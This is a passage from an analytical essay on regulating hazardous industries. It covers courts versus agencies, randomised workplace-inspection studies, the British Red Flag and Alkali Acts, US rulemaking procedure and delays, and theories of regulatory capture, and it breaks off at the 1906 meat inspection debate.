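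One of Fuller's examples is a will that left a varied collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that receives the Renoir may want the Cézanne less and another picture more. Neither museum can argue usefully about one painting until it knows what will happen to the rest. Fuller compares such problems to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

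In the example closest to industrial safety, a person injured at a railway crossing sues, and the court finds the railway negligent for not building an underpass there. If that crossing is no different from the others, the decision implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line. Fuller supposes that building them would kill more people, through blasting accidents for instance, than would die if the railway just put up warning signs. A judge or jury hearing one case would probably never learn this, because the only parties are the injured person and the company.

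An agency could study the whole line before making a rule, and ask for evidence from people who had no part in the original accident. Fuller's argument supports an agency that plans rules for a whole industry, but gives much less support to one that decides a single case through a hearing like a trial. This is because he included administrative tribunals in his account of adjudication, and thought only contracts and direction by a manager suited highly polycentric problems.

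Fuller also accepted that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric elements, and that judges can deal with many of them by revising precedents as new cases reveal new effects. The argument against courts is strongest when a series of lawsuits would take too long to reveal those effects. It also depends on an agency being able to work out the effects better than a court could, which a small agency with poor data might not manage.

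### Pressure on judges and regulators

The comparison so far has assumed that judges and regulators are honest. Glaeser and Shleifer, who blamed the failures of nineteenth-century courts on the influence of rich companies, dropped that assumption in a model where firms can subvert any kind of enforcement if they spend enough. The government in their model can choose private lawsuits after accidents, regulation of precautions, both, or neither.

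The earlier example shows how this could favour regulation. Suppose the firm can now afford the full $100 million, and influencing either a judge or an inspector would cost $5 million. After an accident, the firm would gain by corrupting the judge. An agency that reliably inspected the plant could get the firm to take the precaution with a fine of only $1 million a year, since the precaution costs half that. The firm would lose money by paying $5 million to avoid one such fine. An agency can use small penalties because it doesn't have to wait for a rare accident to impose them.

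Larger companies can do more harm and face larger claims, so they have more to gain from subverting a court. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why the United States turned to regulation as its companies grew. In their 2001 working paper, they write that the model suggests courts are more vulnerable to subversion than regulators, especially when wealth and political power are very unequal. In the version published in 2003, they say only that private litigation "may be" more vulnerable.

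The more cautious wording is better because the result depends on how much each decision is worth to the firm. A regulator's decision can be worth far more than a single lawsuit, for example when it determines whether a new medicine may go on sale. A firm may also deal with the same officials for years, which gives it more opportunities to influence them. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a reply to Shleifer's work, argues more broadly that bias and subversion can affect both courts and regulators, so neither is better in every case. That seems right, which makes the model more useful for comparing particular institutions than for ranking all courts against all agencies.

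### The California inspection study

None of these arguments shows how much good inspectors do. That is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. These workplaces tend to be more dangerous than others, so inspections can look harmful. But injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise even without a visit, so inspections can also look more useful than they are.

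Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared how injuries changed over time at 409 of these workplaces and at 409 that the agency had not chosen. They matched each chosen workplace with one in the same industry and region, picking the closest in number of employees when several were available.

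The researchers measured injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays workers for injuries on the job. They didn't use the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, which makes injuries appear to rise.

Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than expected from the comparison, and the cost of their injury claims was 26% lower. Both results were statistically significant. There was some evidence that the drop in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

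They found no significant harm to the businesses either. During the study, 4.4% of inspected firms closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The table shows the estimated effects on growth that Levine presented in his testimony to Congress the same year.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
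| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The employment figures make a large loss of jobs unlikely. The sales figures are much less informative, because they are still consistent with a fall of 8%.

Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this was a direct saving in workers' compensation. The rest was estimated from a survey in which business executives said that each dollar of direct injury costs led to two to five dollars of other costs, such as lost production. The totals are therefore much less certain than the fall in injuries.

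Levine called the design a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The US Department of Labor disagreed in a review and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group. That group may have included firms that the agency had chosen but never inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. This criticism is fair, and the study is better described as a careful comparison that used random inspections. The reviewers still thought that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

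The study also covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees, in dangerous industries in one state. It did not measure whether the threat of inspection made other firms safer, or what firms spent on rules they would have followed anyway. It measured injuries common enough to count in a few hundred small firms, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters, where the argument about judgment-proof firms matters most.

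The evidence supports using more than one method, because inspections reduced injuries further even though employers already had to carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries regardless of fault.

### Later tests of inspections

The same researchers later studied a larger programme run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year, OSHA listed workplaces with very high injury rates. Local offices that could not visit every workplace on their list entered the number they could manage, and software chose that many at random. This time, the researchers knew which workplaces had been included in the random selection but not chosen.

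Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the main result for 13,251 workplaces on the lists between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that OSHA chose for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, in the year of the inspection and the three years after it. OSHA inspected about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and injuries at those fell by 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, called it "highly suggestive". The trial found no significant effects on the businesses.

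The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, estimating that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The difference is probably due in part to OSHA later inspecting about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. The 4% estimate does not adjust for those inspections, so it is likely too low.

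In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of a serious injury at about $53,500. At that rate, 2.4 injuries cost roughly $128,000 per inspection. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, but employers also spent money fixing hazards, so the net benefit is smaller than the difference between those two figures. The injury figures also came from employers' own reports this time. An inspection might lead an employer to record more injuries, or to hide some to avoid another visit. The researchers focused on serious injuries partly because employers are less likely to leave those out.

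*OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, a sceptical review from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argues that there is no evidence that more inspections or higher fines would make OSHA significantly more effective. The federal results are evidence against the claim about inspections, although extra visits might achieve less if they went to safer workplaces. Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits by choosing workplaces better.

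Inspections can reduce pollution more when regulators use their knowledge to choose which factories to inspect. In an experiment in India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a state environmental regulator to increase inspections at a random set of factories. These factories became more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards, but the extra inspections did not make the regulator more likely to identify the most extreme polluters. The inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had poor information about individual factories.

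## Flexibility: changing safety rules without a new statute

The Indian regulator's inspections worked better when its staff could choose which factories to visit. That freedom is one kind of flexibility, a word that covers several powers. An agency may be able to revise a rule for everyone it regulates, tailor a rule so that one factory or road gets different terms from another, or choose how to enforce a rule, for instance by warning a firm before prosecuting it.

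An agency can have one of these powers without the others. Britain's alkali inspectors, for example, could not change the legal limit on acid gas, but they decided which offenders to take to court. The power to revise rules matters most when a statute contains a technical detail that turns out to be wrong or out of date, as happened with the steering-gear requirement in the 1838 steamboat law.

### The Red Flag Acts

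The best-known British example is the Locomotive Act of 1865, often called the Red Flag Act. Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons and took up most of a country lane. It limited them to 4 miles per hour on open roads and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

The danger was real, since members of Parliament had heard of fatal accidents, but they had little evidence for the exact numbers. Lindsey recounts in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that they proposed several distances for the person on foot, and that one suggestion was to let the crew decide according to the road. One member thought an engine moving at 2 miles per hour would obstruct traffic more than one moving at 10.

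In the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878*, Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England and cut the distance between the engine and the person walking ahead to 20 yards. It also let counties restrict the hours when engines used the roads and permit engines above the normal size. But it kept the speed limits and the requirement for someone to walk ahead.

The bigger problem was the definition of a locomotive, which covered anything on the road driven by steam or "any other than Animal Power". The rules for traction engines therefore also applied to the light motor vehicles that inventors began to build in the 1880s. According to Hansard, the parliamentary record, Lord Harris told the House of Lords in April 1896 that the courts had applied the definition even to a powered tricycle. He believed the rider still needed someone in front with a flag, although Parliament had removed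 that requirement 18 years earlier.

A first bill to free light vehicles lapsed in 1895 when the government fell. When Harris introduced its successor, he admitted that officials had drafted it "in the dark" because Britain had no experience of such machines. That was a good reason not to fix the details in the statute. A. J. Mundella, who chaired a committee on petroleum, urged the Commons to keep the rules "elastic" so they could change as the invention developed. But according to Hansard, Henry Hobhouse thought Parliament should set the speed limit itself.

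Parliament compromised with the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, which exempted vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions and set a maximum speed of 14 miles per hour. The Act also let the Local Government Board, a government department, set lower speed limits and regulate how the vehicles were built and used.

The Board issued its first order less than three months after the Act passed. The order, reprinted in Motors and Motor-Driving's *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, set a general limit of 12 miles per hour, with lower limits of 8 for vehicles from one and a half to two tons and 5 for heavier ones. These limits were to last for six months and then until the Board decided otherwise, so the Board evidently expected to learn from experience. Yet the handbook, which also prints Home Office rules from April 1900, still listed them as current, so an agency that can easily revise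 a rule may still leave it unchanged.

The Board could lower the speed limit as far as it liked but could not raise it above 14 mph, so it took a new statute in 1903 to raise the maximum to 20 mph. A legislature that expects a technology to become safer might do better to let the agency relax a rule as well as tighten it.

Traction engines were still subject to the speed limits set in 1865 when Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* advised employers in 1916 to give their drivers a list of the rules. Parliament later used delegation for heavy vehicles too, when the *Roads Act, 1920* replaced the fixed maximum weight of 14 tons with "such weight as may be prescribed". It had already done something similar for light railways three years after the Red Flag Act, when the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* let the Board of Trade set conditions for them, with a maximum speed of 25 miles per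 hour.

Many writers say that the Red Flag Acts cost Britain its lead in making cars. Lindsey repeats the claim but says that proving it is beyond the scope of the note. Ministers in 1896 thought the law had held the country back, and pointed out that foreigners held the main patents. Critics often put the delay at 30 years, but that is too long for the petrol car, which the German engineers Benz and Daimler introduced in the 1880s. The old rules delayed that technology in Britain by at most 10 to 15 years, and nobody has separated their effect from other causes.

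### The alkali inspectors

Parliament also wrote a numerical standard into the Alkali Act of 1863, with better results. Alkali works treated salt with acid to make chemicals for industry, and gave off hydrogen chloride, a gas that destroyed trees and crops. By the 1850s British works were producing about 115,000 tons of the gas a year. The Environmental Chemistry Group explains in *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* that neighbours who sued usually lost because they could not show which works had caused the damage.

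A manufacturer named William Gossage had invented a tower in 1836 that could capture almost all the gas, so Parliament had good evidence of what was possible when it required works to condense 95% of the gas. Parliament did not specify the method. It first passed the Act for only five years, then made it permanent in 1868.

The first inspector, the chemist Robert Angus Smith, had four sub-inspectors and could choose his own inspection methods. Works could release gas between visits, so one sub-inspector, Alfred Fletcher, designed a sealed device that sampled the air in a flue for several days. The inspectors could therefore improve their monitoring while the limit stayed the same.

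A percentage limit did not cap the total amount of gas, and the percentage was difficult to measure. In 1874 Parliament added a limit of one-fifth of a grain of acid per cubic foot of air leaving the works. The Environmental Chemistry Group says this limit replaced the percentage, but the *Alkali, &c. Works Regulation Act 1906* contains both.

An Act of 1881 added a more flexible duty, requiring owners to use the "best practicable means" of preventing harmful gases from escaping. Under the 1906 definition, this covered the equipment, how people used it and the owner's supervision. As better methods became practicable, inspectors could ask for them without a new statute. Smith and Fletcher had wanted this duty because they thought manufacturers should make every effort at once rather than wait for a perfect technical solution.

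If an owner disputed what was practicable, a court decided. An inspector also couldn't use the duty to demand less hydrogen chloride from a chimney that already met the numerical limit. That limit hardly changed. The amended text of the 1906 Act, recent enough to mention the Environment Agency, still sets it at 0.46 grams per cubic metre, the 1874 figure in metric units.

The inspectors had most freedom in enforcement. Many owners had no trained chemist, so inspectors advised them on running their plants. *Alkali manufactories*, an article from about 1889 republished by HackerNoon, reports that inspectors covered 1,057 works in 1888 and took only two to court, resulting in fines of £20 and £50.

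The small number of prosecutions could mean that advice worked or that inspectors were lenient. For hydrogen chloride, the first explanation is more convincing, because the towers were cheap and the inspectors measured the results. Hawes credits both Smith's conciliatory manner and the simple technology, but also finds that other waste from the same industry escaped control because the works mattered so much to the local economy. Friendly enforcement is probably much less effective when compliance is expensive.

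### The factory inspectors' lost power

The factory inspectors had a much broader power at first. The Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours in textile mills, let the four inspectors make whatever rules they needed to carry it out. They could also act as magistrates and punish people who broke those rules. Parliament took away both powers in 1844. Inspectors then had to bring offenders before ordinary magistrates, and general changes to the requirements had to come from Parliament.

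Parliament restored some flexibility in 1891, in a more cautious form. Once the Home Secretary had certified a process as dangerous, the chief inspector could propose special rules for it, and an employer who objected could go to arbitration. So Parliament was still willing to delegate rule-making, but it no longer let the same official write a rule and judge those accused of breaking it.

### Incomplete law

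In *Incomplete law* (2003), the lawyer Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu offer a general explanation for why legislatures delegate. They call a law complete if it specifies every harmful action so clearly that nobody needs to interpret it. They argue that no general law can meet this standard, because it has to cover many people for a long time and lawmakers can't foresee every case.

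Legislators can leave a law incomplete in two ways. They can describe a harmful result broadly without saying which actions break the law, as negligence law does, or they can list particular actions and miss some harmful ones. Criminal statutes usually take the second approach, because people should be able to know in advance what the state will punish.

The theft of electricity shows how new technology can open a gap in the law. In the late nineteenth century, some Germans connected their homes to the power lines without paying. German law defined theft as taking a thing that belonged to someone else, and the supreme court acquitted the defendants because electricity was not a "thing". The legislature therefore had to add a new offence in 1900. English and American courts were more willing to treat electricity as something people could steal.

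Somebody therefore needs what Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power, the power to interpret a law, adapt it and extend it to new cases. They recommend different holders for different conditions:

- The legislature should keep the power when it can describe the harmful actions in standard terms and it would be unfair to make rules after the event, as in criminal law.
- Courts should have it when the actions vary too much to standardise and change is slow enough for case law to keep up. One example is a company director's duty of loyalty to shareholders.
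- Regulators should have it when change is too fast for legislation and a court would act too late. The case is strongest when the harm would be large and spread to outsiders, and the actions are similar enough for one rule to cover many firms.

In Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation, the regulator sets a standard once. Pistor and Xu add a regulator that keeps watching the industry and changes the rules as it learns.

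The theory fits the 1896 Act well but the 1865 Red Flag Act less well. Pistor and Xu are mainly concerned with harmful actions that a law fails to cover, whereas the Red Flag Act covered light vehicles that posed much less danger than the engines its drafters had in mind. An agency with power to grant exemptions could have solved that problem too.

Pistor and Xu also assume that legislators, judges and regulators all try to do what is best for society. They set aside regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator, because they consider it secondary to incompleteness. The theory can therefore show that someone needs the power to complete a law, but not that a real agency will use that power well.

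### Prescriptive, performance and management-based standards

How often an agency needs to revise a rule depends partly on how it writes the rule. A prescriptive standard specifies the equipment or method a firm must use. A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets it choose the method. A management-based standard requires a firm to study its hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it.

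| Type | Example | What the regulator must know or check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | In 1896, tyres at least 3 inches wide on vehicles of one to two tons | Which design is safe, and whether the firm has used it | Can block better designs |
| Performance | From 1863, condensation of 95% of the acid gas | How to measure the result | Works badly if nobody can measure the result before an accident |
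| Management-based | From 1992, a written hazard analysis at US plants handling dangerous chemicals | Whether the firm's analysis and plan are any good | A firm may produce paperwork without becoming safer |

Most real rules combine prescribed designs with required results. The Local Government Board's order required flat treads but exempted rubber tyres, which left room for at least one newer design. For brakes it set a result, requiring each vehicle to have two independent brakes, either of which could stop a pair of wheels from turning.

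OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, issued the 1992 standard. Chemical plants differ too much for one list of equipment to suit them all. A performance limit on explosions would also be of little use, because a badly run plant can go years without an explosion. OSHA therefore requires each plant to work out what could go wrong and to update the analysis at least every five years.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach suits industries where firms vary widely and regulators find results hard to measure. Balleisen and Brake, in *Historical perspective and better regulatory governance* (2012), link the wider move towards such methods to discontent with rigid rules. The drawback is that much of the judgement moves to the firm. The regulator then needs staff who can tell a serious analysis from a poor one, which may take more expertise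 than checking a physical measurement.

### How a US agency changes a rule

An American agency can't change a binding rule just by announcing a new one. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it normally follows a procedure called notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official daily journal. It cites its legal authority and gives the proposed text or describes the issues.
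2. Anyone may send written evidence or arguments. The Act sets no minimum period, but agencies often allow 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments. Courts expect it to answer the important ones and may require a new round if the final rule differs too much from the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The Act asks for a "concise" statement, but for a major rule the explanation can run to hundreds of pages.
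5. It usually waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
6. People whom the rule affects can challenge it in court. Judges may strike it down if it exceeds the agency's powers or is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means that the agency did not give adequate reasons.

An agency can skip public comment if it has good cause, such as an emergency. It can also issue guidance without comment, but guidance isn't binding the way a rule is. Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that the car-safety regulator had not properly explained why it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts.

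Presidents and Congress have added more stages since 1946. A White House office reviews important rules, usually before the proposal and again before the final version. Agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of the most expensive rules. Congress can cancel a new rule by passing a resolution, which the president may veto.

### How long it takes

The waiting periods in the 1946 Act add up to only a few months, but the rest of the work of making a rule takes much longer. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules from four agencies. The rules took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

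OSHA was slower. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the GAO examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed the delays on extra procedures, changing priorities and the demanding standard of evidence that courts apply to OSHA.

These figures describe important rules, which tend to be the most difficult. The 16 rules in the earlier study were case studies, not a random sample, so their average is a poor guide to how long routine changes take. But a regulator of a new hazard would be writing important rules, so four to seven years is probably a better estimate than the time an agency needs for a small correction.

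### Has rulemaking become rigid?

Many American lawyers think agency rulemaking has become slow and rigid, a problem known as "ossification", a term the law professor Thomas McGarity popularised in a 1992 article. On this view, agencies expect to be sued, so they spend years collecting evidence and answering every possible objection. They also avoid revising old rules, because a revision could be challenged in court too.

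An agency's rule can outlive its scientific basis just as a statute can, as OSHA's experience shows. In 1978 OSHA cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1980 because OSHA had not first shown that the old level posed a significant risk, and OSHA did not issue a new rule with the same limit until 1987. In 1989 it tried to save time by setting limits for 428 substances in one rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified the limit for each substance separately. OSHA went back to its limits from 1971, most of which stayed in force for decades.

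In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and David Harfst describe how the car-safety regulator responded differently to defeats in court, turning away from new rules and relying more on recalls of defective cars. Recalls were easier to defend, but they deal with cars already on the road, whereas a rule can improve every new one.

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the lawyer Jason Webb Yackee tested the theory on much larger sets of rules. In a 2010 article covering many federal agencies, they found little sign that procedures seriously hindered agencies from issuing rules or, in most cases, from issuing them on time. In a second study, of the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, they also found only weak evidence of ossification.

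The two sides are partly measuring different things. Most rules are minor and attract little opposition, so they can dominate a count even if a few major rules take a decade. Data on finished rules also exclude rules that an agency never started because it expected to lose in court. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that American rulemaking as a whole has stalled, but it is much less reassuring about expensive safety rules that a well-funded industry opposes.

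Besides lawsuits, old rules can survive because agencies lack evidence of what the rules have done, and so have little basis for deciding which ones to change. In 2011, President Obama ordered agencies to review their existing rules and find those that no longer served their purpose. Balleisen and Brake point out that neither this order nor a second one in 2012 told agencies how to work out what a rule had done.

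### Predictability and democratic control

Slow procedures also protect firms. A company that builds a plant to last 30 years wants to know that the standard won't change after two. The alkali limit gave manufacturers some of this security, and they became more cooperative once they saw that meeting it kept them out of court. The 1906 Act went further by exempting owners with a certificate of compliance from damages under its special rule for nuisances caused by several works together.

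Tailoring rules can also make the law harder to predict. In 1896 some members of Parliament wanted each county to regulate cars on its own roads. According to Hansard, T. W. Russell, speaking for the government, objected that this would make uniformity impossible. The final Act let the Board make special rules for particular places, so the rules could reflect local conditions without every county writing its own code.

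The democratic objection is that officials make rules nobody voted for. J. Daly, an Irish member, opposed the 1896 bill because it left the regulations to "that hide-bound body, the Local Government Board". Others wanted a promise that the Board would not allow speeds above 10 miles per hour, according to the July debate in Hansard. Parliament responded to these worries by setting the maximum speed and requiring the Board to lay every regulation before both Houses.

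Notice and comment addresses the same objection by letting the public challenge the agency's evidence before a rule takes effect. But large companies can afford to submit far more evidence than most citizens. A time limit, like the five years in the original Alkali Act, instead makes the legislature reconsider the law. That gives elected members more control, but also gives opponents a regular chance to let a useful law lapse.

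These checks do little to limit discretion in enforcement. When an inspector warns a firm instead of prosecuting it, there is usually no draft for the public to comment on and no ruling for a court to review. Smith reported to Parliament every year on the alkali works, in considerable technical detail. But to protect commercial secrets he identified each works only by its registration number, so a reader without the register could not identify them.

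## Specialisation and the risk of capture

Inspectors who can choose to warn a firm instead of prosecuting it need to know the industry well. They usually learn it by working in one field, and with the same companies, for years. If an agency comes to depend on those companies for information, cooperation or political support, it may start to serve them instead of the public. This is regulatory capture, the problem Pistor and Xu set aside. The risk depends partly on how a government divides the work among its agencies.

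### Industry, hazard and task

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to regulate one industry, the railroads. OSHA deals with one kind of hazard, harm to workers, across almost every industry. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a single task, investigating accidents, and leaves the rules to other agencies.

| Specialised by | Example | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
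| Industry | ICC, railroads | Staff learn how one business works | The agency may come to depend on that business |
| Hazard | OSHA, injuries and illness at work | No single industry dominates | Staff know less about each industry |
| Task | NTSB, accident investigation | Investigators can criticise the regulator as well as the firm | They can't make anyone act on what they find |

Early American commissions mostly covered single industries. *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* (Eisner, 1994) dates the big expansion of hazard regulation to the 1960s and 1970s, when Congress turned to pollution, worker safety and consumer products. Congress also gave the newer agencies less discretion by writing specific duties and timetables into their statutes.

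Specialist staff see enough similar cases to recognise patterns, and they don't have to set the work aside when another subject becomes urgent. Responsibility is also clearer. After 1852, for example, Congress knew whom to question about steamboat explosions.

But each specialist remit leaves something out. Britain had no specialist body for road transport before 1914, according to 6 and Heims. Where remits overlap, firms may be able to choose their regulator. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) mentions banks that chose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator.

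An agency that specialises in one industry can still have several aims. A 1970s American Heritage article, *The Controversial World Of The Regulatory Agencies*, points out that the Civil Aeronautics Board was supposed to develop the airlines, keep fares reasonable and make sure that even small cities had flights. These aims conflicted, so no agency could have done well at all of them.

### One ministry for many trades

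Britain put much of its regulation into a single ministry, the Board of Trade. By 1914 the Board dealt with railways, ships, harbours, gas and electricity supply, weights and measures, bankruptcy, patents, and minimum wages in a few badly paid trades. Factories and mines stayed with the Home Office.

The Board was less of a generalist than this list suggests, because it gave most subjects to a specialist department. The railway department dated from 1840 and the shipping department from 1850. The ministers in charge came and went, and no unit oversaw regulation as a whole. According to 6 and Heims, management was well integrated within shipping and within railways, but not between them.

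The political scientist Michael Moran described Victorian regulation as cooperative and "club-like", with officials and businessmen settling matters among themselves, although a broad ministry might seem harder for one industry to control. 6 and Heims accept that the Board had some of these features but argue that the features declined. From the 1880s its railway officials had to mediate between managers, freight customers who wanted lower charges, activist shareholders and an increasingly discontented workforce. That pressure came from well-organised rivals inside one industry, so a separate railway commission might have faced it too.

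Ministries with broad remits also faced conflicts between their duties. When Parliament set up boards in 1909 to fix minimum wages in the "sweated" trades, Board of Trade officials strongly advised the appointed members to resist any link to a living wage. The ministry was responsible for trade, and its officials feared that higher wages would make British exports uncompetitive.

Specialists inside the ministry also sometimes let their rules fall out of date. The Board of Trade's lifeboat requirements stopped increasing at 10,000 tons. When the *Titanic*, at about 46,000 tons, sank in 1912, it carried more boats than the law required, but they had room for only about half the people aboard.

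### The railroads and their commission

*The Marasmus of the ICC*, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952), is the classic American account of a regulator that came to depend on its industry. Marasmus is a wasting disease. Huntington argued that every agency needs political supporters to defend its budget and powers, and that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had relied for too long on the railroads it regulated.

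Farmers and commercial shippers had pushed for the commission in the 1880s, and they backed it until the First World War. By then it had ended the worst discrimination in freight rates, so they lost interest. The railroads had decided they could tolerate regulation, and the commission turned to them for support.

Huntington's best evidence is the ICC's treatment of the railroads' competitors. In 1932 the ICC wrote that there was "substantially no demand" for regulating truck charges to protect customers from high prices. Pressure for regulation came chiefly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges for trucks. The ICC endorsed regulation that year, and Congress gave it control of trucking in 1935, although the main farm organisations and most industrial shippers objected.

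Ships fared worse after the Second World War, when the ICC let railroads keep their rates low on routes where ships competed with them. The coastal and intercoastal fleets shrank from 378 vessels in 1939 to 136 in 1949, but the commission's decisions explain only part of the decline because the war had also interrupted the service.

In 1950 President Truman proposed similar reorganisations of six commissions. The railroads defended the ICC in return for its support, and their witnesses dominated the congressional hearings. The Senate rejected the ICC plan by 66 votes to 13. Huntington writes that the other five commissions "succumbed", but he notes in a footnote to the same article that the Senate also rejected the plan for the Federal Communications Commission. Railroad lobbying probably helped the ICC, but it can't have been the only reason senators voted no.

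Huntington's remedy was to end the ICC's independence and replace it with separate commissions for rail, road and water, all inside the Department of Commerce. That department also promoted transport, and Huntington thought the division between promoting and regulating was artificial. Congress later took the opposite view in the case of nuclear power and separated promotion from regulation.

This evidence is mostly about prices and competition. It shows that a regulator can protect an industry from its rivals, but we can infer little from it about whether the ICC was also lax about railroad safety.

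### From life cycles to bought regulation

Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) generalised such histories into a life cycle. In gestation, anger about some abuse builds until reformers get a statute passed. The young commission is keen but inexperienced, and faces a well-organised industry. As it matures, the public stops paying attention and the commission becomes more concerned with the industry's health. In old age it mainly defends the status quo.

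The cycle fits the ICC well, as expected, since the ICC was one of the main agencies it was based on. Weingast (1978) offered a less fatalistic version, in which producers dominate an agency when ordinary voters stop caring about the issue at elections, but a captured agency can recover if voters start to care again.

The economist George Stigler went further than either in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, "as a rule", industries acquired regulation and it served mainly their benefit from the start, rather than coming to do so over time. An industry could ask the state for four things: cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Cash was often the least attractive, because it would draw newcomers who would take a share. Limits on new competitors avoided that problem. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics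 Board had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. If railroads influenced the limits, states should have been stricter where trucks threatened them most, which was on short journeys. In simplified notation, the model was:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of a rail journey) + d × (percentage of good roads)

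The results fit the prediction. For four-wheel trucks, each extra 100 miles in the average rail journey was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Limits were also higher in states with more farm trucks and in states with better roads. Stigler reports that all three factors were statistically significant, but in the printed results for six-wheel trucks, road quality was not (t = 1.15, against a usual threshold of about 2).

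A legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones, so that result fits either theory. The railroad result is harder to explain without lobbying, but it is still a correlation. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. Both states let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

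Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Even sympathetic readers think the article claimed too much. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman keeps a milder version of Stigler's argument, in which a safety rule can benefit the public on balance and still help large firms, because small rivals find it harder to pay for compliance.

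### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. For decades, writers have cited as evidence of capture an 1892 letter that shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. In it, Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to become more sympathetic to railroads as it aged.

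They also object to Stigler's advice to work out a law's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners is bound to succeed. To claim capture, they write, a researcher should:

1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could test and reject.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, effectively enough to explain a good part of the change.

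By this standard, Huntington's case is much stronger than the Olney letter. Congress had told the ICC to regulate all forms of transport impartially, but the commission favoured the railroads, and there is a long record of the railroads lobbying for it.

Carpenter and Moss also call capture "weak" if the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation, and "strong" if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They call it "corrosive" when an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. This is the more obvious worry for a dangerous technology, and deregulation would make it worse.

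They admit that their standard will miss some real cases, because proof of intent is hard to find and regulators may come to think like the people they deal with every day. Under their definition, that shift in thinking wouldn't count as capture unless firms set out to cause it. The distinction matters to a historian assigning blame, but anyone designing an agency should guard against excessive deference whether or not a company planned it, because it is dangerous either way.

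### The meatpackers and inspection

The US Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is a good test case for this standard. The usual account is that Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in Chicago's meat plants, and Theodore Roosevelt and Congress responded. In 1963 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued instead that the largest packers had wanted federal inspection because it would hurt their smaller competitors.

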